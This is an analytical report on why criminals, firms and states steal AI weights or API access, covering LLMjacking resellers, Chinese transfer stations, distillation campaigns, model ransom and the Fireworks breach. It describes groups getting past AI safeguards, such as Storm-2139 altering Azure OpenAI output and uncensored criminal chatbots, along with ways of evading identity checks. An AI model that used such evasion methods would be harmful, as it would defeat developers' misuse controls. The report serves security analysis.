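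Getting caught is a more serious obstacle to a public service. Banerjee suggests that a developer could train its model to react to a secret passphrase, then type the phrase into a suspicious service to see whether it is running a stolen copy. Li describes a test that needs no preparation. Models that share weights tend to give the same wrong answers to questions about rare facts, so a developer could compare the service's mistakes with those of its own model. A reseller also needs a steady supply of customers to keep its rented machines busy, and advertising to customers would attract the developer's attention. The cloud company could then close the reseller's account. So Banerjee's conclusion probably holds for public resale, though more because of the risk of getting caught than because of price.

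### Who might still come out ahead

Very heavy users could save a great deal of money by hosting a stolen model. An AI consultant told Axios that one company accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month (*Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO*, 2026). Sacra reports that Anthropic's five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or more than $8 billion. But hosting a stolen model at that scale would involve large data centres and many employees, any of whom could report it. These customers can also lawfully spend less by negotiating a discount or moving some of their work to a cheaper model. One chief executive told Axios that some open-source models are as good.

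Someone who already owns idle accelerators pays only for power. SemiAnalysis' measurements imply that eight H200s draw about 11 kilowatts when running Kimi K2.6. At an assumed 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs about $9,600 a year, or 4 cents per million tokens at full load. The break-even point against a price of $5 per million tokens falls to about two billion tokens a year, and reselling at a tenth of the official price becomes profitable.

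However, few owners have reason to leave such chips idle when they could rent them out. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that one-year contracts for H100s rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026 and that on-demand capacity had sold out. Nebius raised its H200 price from $4.50 to $5.40 in October 2026, according to TMTPost's *GPU租赁最高涨21%，云计算服务提供商Nebius盘前涨超9%*. An owner who runs a stolen model gives up that income, which is a cost just as rent is. The exception applies mainly to owners who can't rent out their chips, such as a government that keeps them for secret work, and to criminals who have hijacked someone else's.

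A thief selling a model that the developer hasn't released has no official price to beat. Banerjee allows for this case but expects the developer to win the customers back by releasing its best model, unless bureaucracy slows it down. This argument is weaker when the developer has held the model back because it is dangerous. Anthropic restricts Claude Mythos 5.2 to approved security and life-science users because its abilities could help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons. Releasing it to everyone would defeat the purpose of the restriction. A thief could therefore charge people who can't get the model legally a high price for private access.

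A thief who sells the file to a government also avoids the running costs. Banerjee doubts the file's value but mentions a possible price of $100 million or more. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put open-weight models six to seven months behind the frontier in cyber abilities, a longer gap than the couple of months Banerjee assumes. Even so, a government that paid $100 million for such a short lead probably wouldn't be doing it to save on API fees.

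### Which attackers have room for a saving

The thief must also pay for the theft itself. The whole budget of an attacker at either of RAND's two lowest levels would barely cover a trial of the stolen model. A level 1 attacker's $1,000 would rent eight H200s for 23 hours, and a level 2 attacker's $10,000 would rent them for less than ten days. Banerjee considers it very unlikely, but possible, that hacking will become easy enough for weak attackers to steal weights. Even then, they would be unable to pay for the hardware.

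For the higher levels, assume that the attacker spends the whole budget, uses the model for five months and rents B200s in servers of eight at the speeds above. Assume also that the legal alternative costs $5 per million tokens. The theft then saves money only if the attacker would otherwise have spent more than this on API access:

| RAND level | Cost of the theft | Yearly API spending needed to break even |
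|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1 million | $3 million |
| 4 | $10 million | $28 million |
| 5 | $1 billion | $2.8 billion |

At level 3, some companies must spend enough on API access for theft to be cheaper, since Anthropic's 11,900 largest customers spend an average of about $2.2 million a year. But a company with a bill of $4 million would save only about $400,000 over the five months, before paying any engineers, and would risk prosecution. At level 4, a state that reuses its hacking tools may pay much less than $10 million for one more theft, which lowers the API bill at which theft becomes cheaper. It could then save a few million dollars on a large bill, a small return for an agency that can afford operations of that size. At level 5, theft would save almost no one money, because hardly anyone spends $2.8 billion a year on API access.

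Stealing the weights could cost an insider the least, since an employee who can already read them might copy them for very little money. Running the model would still cost that employee hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so an insider who wanted money would do better to sell the weights to somebody who already had the hardware.

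## Criminals who resell, misuse or ransom AI models

Stealing weights rarely saves money, but stealing access does, because the victim pays for the computing as well as the model. Some criminals resell stolen access. Others sell access to models for uses the developers forbid, or steal a company's private model and threaten to publish it unless the company pays.

### Resale of stolen access

Google Cloud's November 2026 study of LLMjacking draws on break-ins that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated that year at financial, retail, technology and transport companies. Sugue reports that in several of these break-ins, the victim had never switched on the AI services the attackers used. In *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, Muncaster (2026) writes that some criminals break in while others run what Google calls LLM Mixers, services that pool stolen access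 and sell it to subscribers.

One of these services, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use of models it advertises as the most advanced. A comparable legal subscription costs $100 to $250, according to Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*. A criminal supplying Jet Night with keys made more than 500,000 calls to AI models in under eight hours and left the victim with a bill of nearly $1 million, or about $2 a call. That bill equals the monthly fees of some 16,000 Jet Night customers.

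Google concludes from the price gap that Jet Night can make a profit only with stolen keys. The arithmetic supports this, though resellers can also avoid paying in other ways. *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026), a report for the identity company Okta, describes a service called Poison Claude that sells cheap access to Anthropic's models on the illegal market. It does this by collecting the $100 bonus credits that Amazon's cloud business offers, which are a limited form of free legal access. A configuration error by the service's operators revealed nearly 900 active users.

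A service like Jet Night could in principle run on stolen weights. Renting a server with eight B200s costs about $600,000 a year, which about 830 customers paying $60 a month would cover. If the theft cost $1 million, the most RAND expects a criminal group to spend on one operation, and the model stayed attractive for five months, the service would need about 4,200 customers to break even, not counting engineers' pay. Those customers would all share the one server, on a plan advertised as unlimited.

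API keys are much easier to get than model weights. Okta examined a batch of stolen data that appeared on Telegram in August 2026. It came from 5,871 infected computers and contained thousands of working login tokens for technology and AI companies and dozens of valid API keys. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* mentions a criminal server that was managing more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including keys for AI services. A reseller who can get keys this way has little reason to attempt the much harder theft of weights and then pay for the hardware to run them.

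### What the buyers want

There is little evidence about buyers, and most of it comes from companies that sell security products. Unit 42, the research and incident-response team of Palo Alto Networks, says many buyers are developers looking for cheap access. Kirk found discounts of 70% to 90% and thinks some buyers may not realise they are breaking the AI company's terms, because the sellers' websites look professional.

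Other buyers are criminals themselves. An expert at the security company eSentire says many hacker crews "just want LLM tools", as other people do. They could often open an ordinary account, but Kirk points out that investigators find it harder to trace an attack run through somebody else's AI account, so a criminal might prefer a stolen account even at the full legal price.

In 2024, Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* also described sales to people banned by an AI company and to customers in sanctioned countries. These buyers are availability-driven, as are many users of transfer stations, the Chinese resellers that pass requests to foreign models. One seller may therefore serve customers with different motives. Free access for everyone would draw away customers who want a lower price or have no account, but not an attacker who wants their activity logged under someone else's name.

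Demand for stolen accounts is growing quickly. In September 2026 Google reported that average underground prices for accounts with Gemini, Claude and coding tools such as Cursor Pro and Devin had more than doubled since the start of the year (Mitchell, 2026, *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*). Kasada, which sells protection against bots, counted average sales of 3,845 paid AI accounts a day on the criminal markets it monitors in the first quarter of 2026, up from six a day in the previous quarter, while supply was almost flat.

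Kasada's increase is large partly because it starts from almost nothing, and average prices can also rise when sellers switch to more expensive plans. Still, higher sales and higher prices together suggest growing demand for these accounts rather than a shortage of them. Neither figure shows whether the new customers want to pay less or to hide their identity.

Cutting legal prices would probably win over some buyers, since stolen access is a poor product. Jet Night has announced several outages, probably because victims discovered the break-ins and cancelled the keys. Unit 42 warns that resellers may pass requests to weaker models than the customer paid for, or search the customer's sessions for sensitive data. These resellers compete on price despite offering worse service than the legal seller, unlike Newell's pirates, who competed by offering better service.

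Suppose a customer pays a reseller m per month and values the reliability and privacy of a legal account at h. The customer prefers the legal account when

p < m + h

With m at $60 and h at $40, buyers will choose the legal service at any price below $100. But the reseller pays little or nothing for computing, so it can cut its own price almost to zero. If it charges $20, the legal price has to fall below $60, and a developer competing on price alone would eventually have to charge less than h. Cancelling stolen keys faster makes the reseller's service less reliable, which raises h without reducing the developer's revenue from its other customers.

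### The Fireworks AI breach

The same trade seems to have led criminals to model weights in October 2026, although they were probably looking for something else. Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, found on 6 October that somebody was using its internal credentials without permission. It began notifying customers the next day and published a first notice on 9 October. According to 杨, the attackers had reached secrets (keys and passwords that programs use to log in to other services) that Fireworks stored for a small number of customers' evaluation jobs. 林 (2026), in *警惕AI資安風險*, notes that at that stage Fireworks had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets.

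Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that criminals attacked an outside cloud company hosting Fireworks' research machines on 23 October. The next day they reached the machines through that company and ran an unauthorised workload. Fireworks detected the intrusion the same day and has seen no successful attack on its customer-facing systems since 25 October.

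Fireworks published a longer notice on 9 November, after investigating with Unit 42's help. The attackers had reached billing addresses, invoices and account balances. For a limited number of accounts, they had also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models". Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) attributes these findings to the investigation of the early October break-in. Fireworks says it has no evidence that customers' prompts or the models' answers leaked from its inference service, which does not keep this data by default.

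According to 杨, the notice describes a financially motivated group that wanted access tokens for AI models, to resell through illegal gateways. Greig likewise reports that Fireworks considers its breaches part of the wave of LLMjacking that Google had described a week earlier. If that is right, the attackers were looking for access tokens when they found the model weights nearby.

What happened to Fireworks' customers mostly fits this explanation. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how a key that the coding company Cursor had issued to Fireworks opened a store of records from coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace. At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' credentials to read driver's licence data. Reading that data has nothing to do with reselling AI access, though it could still make money. According to Notion's *Fireworks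 AI incident* (2026), the exposed data included chat transcripts, and the incident affected fewer than 1% of Notion customers' workspaces.

This account is incomplete because Fireworks linked a criminal group only to the early October incident and did not say who was behind the later one. Fireworks also has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation in which its customers' models were not the target. But if the weights had been the target, one would expect a ransom demand or an attempt to sell them, and none of the press reports from November mentions either.

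The weights were probably not worth much to a reseller. "Incomplete models" could mean models still in training or files with parts missing, and either would be hard to sell as a service. Notion used Fireworks to run open-weight models, and if the affected models were customised versions of these, anyone could download most of what they contained for free. The weights would be worth more to a thief who wanted a customer's particular improvements.

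The breach suggests that thieves' motives may not predict what they will take. Cheaper API access might have reduced demand for the keys and made the break-in less attractive. But once inside, a group with no plan to steal weights could have copied whatever it found and looked for a buyer afterwards.

### Uses that the developer would refuse

Some buyers of stolen access want output that no legal account is supposed to give them. In December 2024 Microsoft sued members of a group it calls Storm-2139 in a federal court in Virginia. According to Microsoft, they got into its Azure OpenAI service with login details that customers had exposed, changed what the service would produce, and resold access with instructions for making forbidden images, including sexual images of celebrities made without their consent. Microsoft divides the group into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted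 and supplied them; and users, who made the images. In February 2025 it named four members, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

A free account that still refused their requests would not have satisfied these users, so they wanted control, not just cheaper access. They didn't need the weights, though, because the group had found a way to get forbidden images from a model running on Microsoft's computers. They wanted to escape one set of rules, and probably had no interest in retraining the model or running it for years without Microsoft.

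The rule for stolen keys needs a small change to cover such cases. Let e be the share of the control value that a stolen account provides, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it). The account is worth V + ek − s and the weights are worth V + k − c, where s is the cost of getting the account. Stealing the weights is the better choice only when

(1 − e)k > c − s

For a user with k = 300, c = 200 and s = 1, the weights are worth stealing if the account provides no control, because the left side is 300 and the right side is 199. If the account provides 60% of the control the user wants, the left side falls to 120 and the account is the better choice. A developer that makes its safeguards harder to evade lowers e, which prevents misuse of the API but makes the weights more attractive to anyone who was relying on evading them.

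The model's owner can still monitor what these customers do through a stolen account, which is a serious drawback for them. Microsoft noticed the activity in July 2024 and later obtained a court order to seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft says members of the group then began to blame one another. If the users had run a private copy of the model, Microsoft would have had no requests to trace.

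Open-weight models remove that risk and have supplied much of the market for criminal chatbots. WormGPT, which appeared on hacking forums in 2023, offered help with phishing emails and malicious code. Its seller said it used GPT-J, an open-weight model from 2021 with six billion parameters, and charged €550 a year. OpenAI's paid version of ChatGPT cost $240 a year at the time and was much more capable. WormGPT's customers paid more than twice as much for a worse model because it would not refuse their requests and somebody else had set it up.

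WormGPT closed in August 2023, but others reused the name. In 2025 the security company Cato Networks found that one such service relied on Grok, a commercial model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and another on Mixtral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. Google reported in February 2026 that a service called Xanthorox, advertised as having an independent model, depended on commercial ones. The security company Rapid7 describes some criminal AI services as public models resold at inflated prices, and many as short-lived or deceptive, but it considers the demand real.

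Most of the work, such as writing persuasive emails, was undemanding, so existing models were good enough and the capability gap g was close to zero. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that people with suspected links to the Chinese state have also run open-weight models in hacked cloud systems. Secrecy may matter more to them than cost.

More recent evidence also suggests that criminals can do a lot without the strongest models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, some of them run by financially motivated criminals. Apart from one case of distillation, all used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than the more capable Fable or Mythos. But Anthropic launched Fable 5 only in June, and the stronger models may have had better safeguards.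 Anthropic also says it chose notable cases, not typical ones. Criminals may have been content with the weaker models, or they may have failed to get what they wanted from the stronger ones. If they failed, g is larger than it looks, and some of them might be interested in stolen weights.

### What happened with Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike, a program that security testers use to imitate an attacker inside a network, is a longer-running example of software that criminals want but its maker won't sell them. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers, so ransomware gangs have relied on cracked copies, which run without a valid licence.

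Leaked messages from one such gang, Conti, show that price mattered little. The journalist Brian Krebs reported in 2022 that Conti had budgeted $60,000 to obtain a valid licence. About half was for the licence and the rest was for a legitimate company that secretly bought it on Conti's behalf. A 50% discount would have saved Conti some money, but the gang would still have needed the intermediary.

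Most of the demand for cracked copies of Cobalt Strike exists because criminals can't buy legal ones. The software runs on the customer's own machines, so a legal copy would give them almost everything a cracked one does except anonymity, since each licensed copy contains a number that identifies the customer. Fortra could end most of this demand by selling to everyone, but it would then be supplying ransomware gangs directly. Similarly, an AI developer that refuses to help with cyberattacks could reduce criminals' demand for stolen weights by dropping that refusal, but it would then be helping the attackers itself.

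Fortra chose enforcement instead, and in spring 2023 a US court allowed it, Microsoft and the health-sector security group Health-ISAC to disrupt servers running cracked copies. Microsoft had connected ransomware associated with such copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. In June 2024 police forces working through Europol reported 690 internet addresses to service providers in 27 countries, and 593 of the addresses (86%) were offline by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra said the number of unauthorised copies it observed had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had seized more than 200 domains, and servers were taken down on average less than a week after detection in the United States and less than two weeks after detection worldwide.

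That is a large reduction without a price cut, though Fortra counted only the copies it could see. Some attackers had also switched to alternatives such as Sliver, a similar tool that is free to download. A criminal who switches tools no longer appears in Fortra's figures but may be attacking just as many companies. People whom AI developers refuse to serve can likewise switch to open-weight models.

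Investigators would also have fewer ways to find stolen weights. Cobalt Strike's control servers have to communicate with infected computers over the internet, so researchers can find many of these servers by scanning. A service such as Jet Night is similarly exposed because customers have to reach it. But a thief who runs a model on private machines for private use doesn't have to accept any outside connections.

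### Holding a model to ransom

In the second quarter of 2026 Mandiant investigated several cases in which criminals took proprietary AI material from companies in North America and Europe and threatened to publish it. The victims were in technology, healthcare, pharmaceuticals, media and entertainment. One healthcare organisation lost drug research and a proprietary model. Mitchell reports that the attackers took source code, prompts, model scripts and secrets from a company that generates media with AI.

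Only the healthcare case clearly involved a particular model, and the thieves took it together with the drug research, so it's hard to say which gave them more leverage. It's also unclear from the available accounts whether "model" meant the weights or other files needed to build it. But the attackers offered to keep the material secret in return for money, so neither cheaper access nor control of the model explains the theft.

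The thieves' earnings depend on how much the victim would lose if the weights were published and how far it trusts the thieves' promise not to publish them. Suppose, with invented figures, that publication would cost a company $20 million and that paying would reduce the chance of it from 90% to 40%. Paying would then cut the company's expected loss by $10 million, so it should be willing to pay up to that amount. If the thieves demand $5 million and one victim in four pays, they collect an average of $1.25 million per theft, enough to justify a $1 million operation.

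Backups let a company recover files that attackers have encrypted, but they don't stop attackers from releasing its secrets. Threatening to release a model works only if the model is secret, so nobody could extort DeepSeek by threatening to publish R1, whose weights are already public. A frontier developer with closed weights has far more to lose than most companies. Cheaper API access might reduce its losses slightly, because a leaked copy would take away less revenue, but it would still want to keep its methods from competitors and its model from people who might misuse it.

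Frontier weights are a bad investment for most criminals if they have to run the model and find customers for it. A thief who demands a ransom needs only somewhere to store a few terabytes and a way to contact the victim, not sixteen GPUs, engineers or customers. A group could therefore make money by stealing a model even if it could not afford to run it for a month.

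## Companies and developers refused legal access

Many people who would pay for a frontier model cannot do so legally, because developers refuse customers from certain countries and companies with certain owners. Most who still want a model buy access through an intermediary and show little sign of wanting the weights. However, some AI companies use the same intermediaries to collect material for training their own models, and these companies have much more reason to want a copy of the weights.

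### Rules that exclude customers

Most exclusions are the developers' own decisions. According to *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia or Iran, and may suspend people who use or resell it from there. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China either, but until September 2025 a Chinese company could get an account through a subsidiary registered elsewhere. Anthropic closed that route with *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), and now refuses any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from an unsupported region. For example, a Singapore firm that is 60% owned by Chinese companies can't get an account, even if all its staff and customers are in Singapore.

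Anthropic gives two main reasons for the ban. Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with the intelligence services, and the companies could use Claude to improve competing models. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) puts the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions. If that is right, many of the excluded companies had been paying for legal access, which is good evidence of availability-driven demand. But some of them may have been using Claude to train other models, and nobody outside Anthropic can say how many.

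A country list works only if the developer knows where its customers are. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some users of its consumer plans for a government photo ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID* (2026). Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an organisation that has to verify itself must also give its legal name, address and registration number. These details identify the company, but finding out who ultimately owns more than half of it can take much more research.

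The law also excludes some customers. US sanctions forbid American companies to deal with listed people and organisations, and they block most trade with a few countries, such as Iran and Cuba. Separate export controls restrict who may receive particular technologies. On 12 June 2026 the US government applied these controls to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, barring foreign nationals from both models, even those living in the United States. Freifeld (2026), in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*, reports that officials feared military intelligence users in China and elsewhere could deploy the models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Access returned on 1 July, after the government lifted the controls.

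For almost three weeks, a customer in London had no more legal access to Fable 5 than one in Beijing. The model had been on sale for only three days, so few customers had probably come to depend on it. But the order showed foreign companies that a government can withdraw a model overnight, which gives them a reason to value independence from the developer. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. If such orders become common, some customers who now want only an account may start to want a model that nobody can switch off.

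A developer can lift its own restrictions on customers but not those set by law. There is no general US embargo on China, so Anthropic and OpenAI could probably serve many more Chinese customers if they chose to. They would then need the Chinese government's permission, because China requires AI services to register and pass a security assessment. A developer therefore can't decide on its own to offer free access to the whole world.

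### Transfer stations

Developers in China who can't open an account often use a transfer station, a server abroad that passes their requests to the AI company under one of the station's own accounts and sends back the answers. Users change one address in their software's settings and pay in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, so they don't need a foreign credit card. Zilan Qian (2026) describes the trade in *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, drawing on public discussions, desk research and informal conversations. The customers include professors, students, tech workers, hobbyists, and companies that use Claude for internal work or build it into their products. Smaller resellers buy access wholesale and resell it on the shopping site Taobao.

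The evidence about academic researchers is firmer. Zhang and colleagues started with papers from two large AI conferences in 2024 and found 92 projects whose public code called a language model's API. Of these, 21 used an unofficial service of this kind. By searching for the same web addresses in other public code, they identified 17 services used in 187 papers. Most of the papers' authors worked at institutions in places such as China, where official access is restricted. They probably weren't trying to hide what they were doing, because they had published their code, including the address of the unofficial service, alongside papers that carried their names.

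Sellers usually charge one yuan for a dollar's worth of tokens, a discount of around 86% at about seven yuan to the dollar. Qian reports prices as low as a tenth or even a twentieth of Anthropic's. Chinese developers describe the business with a phrase that means "one fish, three meals", because the seller profits from the access, from cheating on the product and from the customer's data.

Sellers pay much less than the official price for access. They open accounts in bulk to collect Anthropic's $5 of free credit, resell other people's unused quota, exploit discounts for companies and universities, or split a $200 subscription among several customers. Some accounts come from people using stolen credit cards. *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud* (Willison, 2026) summarises an investigation by Matt Lenhard that found similar methods, as well as sellers who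 send requests through other companies' unprotected support chatbots.

A seller can save more by secretly using a cheaper model than the customer chose, or can charge for more tokens than the work required. Some of the extra tokens come from switching accounts to evade restrictions. After each switch, the station loses access to the text that Anthropic stored for the previous account, so the customer pays full price to send it again.

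The logs may be worth more than either cheap access or control of the model. A station's server handles every prompt and answer in full, and records of coding sessions are especially useful for training because they include solutions that a person has checked. Several Chinese developers say that stations offer cheap access only to attract customers and make their profit from the logs. Qian could not verify that stations sell logs systematically, but did find collections of unclear origin on Hugging Face containing Claude Opus 4.6's reasoning. Low prices don't prove that stations sell logs, since free credit and stolen cards could explain at least some of them.

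### An audit of what the sellers deliver

Customers can't see which model answers them. Zhang and colleagues sent the same questions to three of the 17 services and to the official APIs. On medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official API and about 37% through the services.

Qian includes this result in a finding of widespread model swapping across all 17 services, but the audit does not go that far. Zhang and colleagues also tried to identify each model by its "fingerprint", the characteristic way it answers a fixed set of questions. The model that the three services sold as Gemini 2.5 Flash still matched the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the fall in the score may have another cause, such as different settings.

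The evidence of swapping is stronger for other models. The audit fingerprinted eight models, none of them Claude, at each of the three services, and 11 of the 24 fingerprints matched a model other than the one on sale. Two services appeared to answer requests for GPT-5 with GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model from China. In four of the 11 cases, though, the fingerprint matched a newer or larger model than the one ordered. A service trying to cheat customers would have no reason to do that, so some mismatches may come from careless routing or errors in the test.

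The sellers are also hard to hold to account. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

Qian found that each identity check meant to cut off the accounts these services depend on has created a business in getting past it. Some companies supply foreign phone numbers for sign-up codes. AI tools can produce convincing fake IDs and faces for remote checks, and agents reportedly recruit people in poorer countries to verify themselves in person. There is no good figure for the price of a verified Claude identity. In an earlier trade, dealers sold iris scans of people in Cambodia and Kenya for under $30. If a Claude identity cost $30, and its account served ten customers for a month before Anthropic banned it, the check would add $3 to each customer's monthly bill. A ban also interrupts the service,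 which may bother customers more than the added cost.

### Why buyers put up with the logging

A transfer station's customers let a stranger read everything they send. They can't modify the model, and the service may disappear without notice. An official account would give them more control in almost every respect. The station does hide them from the AI company, which sees the station's account and address instead of theirs, but few customers seem to be paying for that. Most appear to want ordinary use of a good model at a low price. The buyers in Lenhard's investigation also wanted cheap tokens, along with a way around regional limits.

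Developers who use transfer stations may still care about privacy. They can't choose an official account instead, because they can't get one. Suppose that access is worth 100 to a developer, that keeping their code secret is worth 60, and that a station charges 10. Using the station leaves the developer 30 better off than going without, so they accept the logging even though they dislike it. Others may not realise that the operator can read their requests. Some Chinese developers do worry about this, and have built their own proxies and published instructions for others. Companies with the most to hide may avoid transfer stations altogether, in which case we can't learn about them by studying the stations' customers.

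It's harder to tell whether these customers want a lower price or just access, because a transfer station offers both. Opening official sales in China at the normal price would separate the two motives. If the station charges 10 for what Anthropic sells for 100, a customer would switch only if they valued the official account's reliability and privacy at more than 90. A software company with valuable code might, but a student probably wouldn't. The three services in the audit also sell DeepSeek's models, which people in China can buy legally, so regional limits can't be their whole appeal.

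Very few of these customers would plausibly steal weights. They would have to use tens of billions of tokens a year before hosting a stolen model became cheaper than the official API, and they currently pay a small fraction of the official price. If Anthropic closed every transfer station, most would have to settle for a model they could get lawfully.

### Companies that train on the answers

Some customers of the same services want a stronger model's answers to train their own weaker models, a practice called distillation. They may also have the stronger model invent practice tasks, grade the weaker model's attempts, or write out its reasoning step by step for the weaker model to imitate.

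In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes more than 150,000 exchanges (a request and its answer) to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. In June Anthropic told two US senators that operators linked to Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. That averages 640,000 a day, but only about 26 per account, no more than a busy programmer might send. By September Anthropic had accused seven Chinese AI labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to an Alibaba operation, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026).

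In a joint advisory from the same month, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI) of taking billions of tokens from US models. The agencies say the companies did this partly through transfer stations and partly by sharing premium subscriptions among teams of developers to save money. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and say it greatly shortened development and reduced training costs.

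Some details in the advisory are doubtful. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled by mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Sonnet 4.5 in September, months after DeepSeek released R1 in January. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, then suspended it until July, the same month Moonshot published K3, so Moonshot would have had at most a few weeks to collect and use the data. Moonshot could have used it in the last stage of training, but Fable is unlikely to have shaped the whole model.

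Anthropic gives more specific evidence. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched request data from Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. But Anthropic competes with these companies and wants tighter export controls, and outsiders can't examine the account data.

A spokesperson for China's commerce ministry calls the accusations groundless and describes distillation as a common and neutral technique, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). The spokesperson adds that some US companies have disclosed distilling Chinese models. Alibaba did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the June letter. It also had not replied to the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, when the newspaper published Chen and Zhang's *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm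 lack substance* (2026). A former research director at the Chinese AI company SenseTime told the newspaper that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it.

Much of China's reply concerns whether distillation is acceptable, but one argument addresses whether these companies did it. In Global Times' *China slams US’ planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026), the ministry points out that leading Chinese and US models come out close together, which would leave little time for copying. But Anthropic says that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If so, a company can start copying a model almost as soon as it is released.

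One test of a thief's motive is whether a free and open API would satisfy them. If the accusations are broadly right, it wouldn't satisfy these companies, because they want a model they can own and sell. They would use the API to collect more training data. The timing supports this. US agencies say the distillation had begun by late 2024, before Anthropic excluded Chinese-owned subsidiaries, so that stricter rule can't have caused it. The much larger Alibaba campaign came after the rule, which evidently didn't prevent it.

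Wider legal access could therefore help these companies become independent of the developers that provide it. It could also make distillation harder. Anthropic found one network of more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts that mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to detect. According to ClawBeat, labs also bought users' transcripts from resellers. If ordinary Chinese customers could open official accounts, resellers would have fewer unrelated requests to mix with distillation requests and fewer transcripts to sell. Nobody has measured either effect, so it's unclear which is larger.

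### Whether a distiller would also want the weights

A distilled model is usually worse than the original. The Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser who accused China of distilling on an industrial scale, said the copiers could not reproduce the full capabilities of US models. A company that obtained a model's weights would have its full capabilities.

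The weights would also be more useful than API access for training another model. Through an API, a company usually sees only the words the model produced. With the weights, it could calculate the probability of every word the model might have produced, which gives it more information to train on. It could also read reasoning that the developer normally hides. Anthropic says Moonshot tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, which suggests there is some demand for it.

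A defence against distillation can make the weights more attractive. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise US companies that suspect distillation to subtly alter their models' API answers so that the copier learns less. A company that had been content to distil might then see more value in a private copy of the weights, because nobody could tamper with its answers.

Saving money on requests would be a poor reason to steal the weights. The 28.8 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba would total about 265 billion tokens if each had 8,192 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. They would cost about $1.5 million at Opus 5.5's price without caching, or $150,000 through a transfer station at a tenth of that price. Generating the same answers from stolen weights would take eight rented B200s almost four months and cost about $180,000, assuming the model has around a trillion parameters. The company would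 also have to get the chips, which US export controls make harder for a Chinese buyer.

Another disadvantage of stolen weights is that they soon go out of date. MiniMax's quick switch to a new Claude model suggests that distillers want whatever model is best at the moment.

Selling the stolen model would be risky because its owner could probably recognise it. In a controlled test of six services whose models were known, the fingerprinting method that Zhang and colleagues used was right 96% of the time. In the main audit, it still identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three services, even though the model's medical score had fallen by more than half. A thief could retrain the model to change its fingerprint, and a match is not proof. Publishing the weights, as DeepSeek and Moonshot do with their own models, would be far riskier because the owner could compare the files directly.

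A company caught with stolen weights would also have a much weaker defence than one caught distilling. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale, and China's government defends the practice as normal. Breaking into a company and copying its files is a crime in both countries. US officials have already threatened sanctions over distillation, so they would probably respond more harshly to a proven theft. That risk matters a great deal to a company with an international business, like Alibaba, and less to a small firm with no foreign customers or one that expects its government to protect it.

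Suppose, with invented figures, that selling a stolen model would earn a company $300 million more than selling a distilled one, that the theft would cost $10 million, and that exposure would cost $2 billion. The net gain of $290 million would justify the theft only if the chance of exposure were below 14.5% (290 ÷ 2,000). The chance would probably be higher than that if the model were on public sale, because its rightful owner could query it repeatedly.

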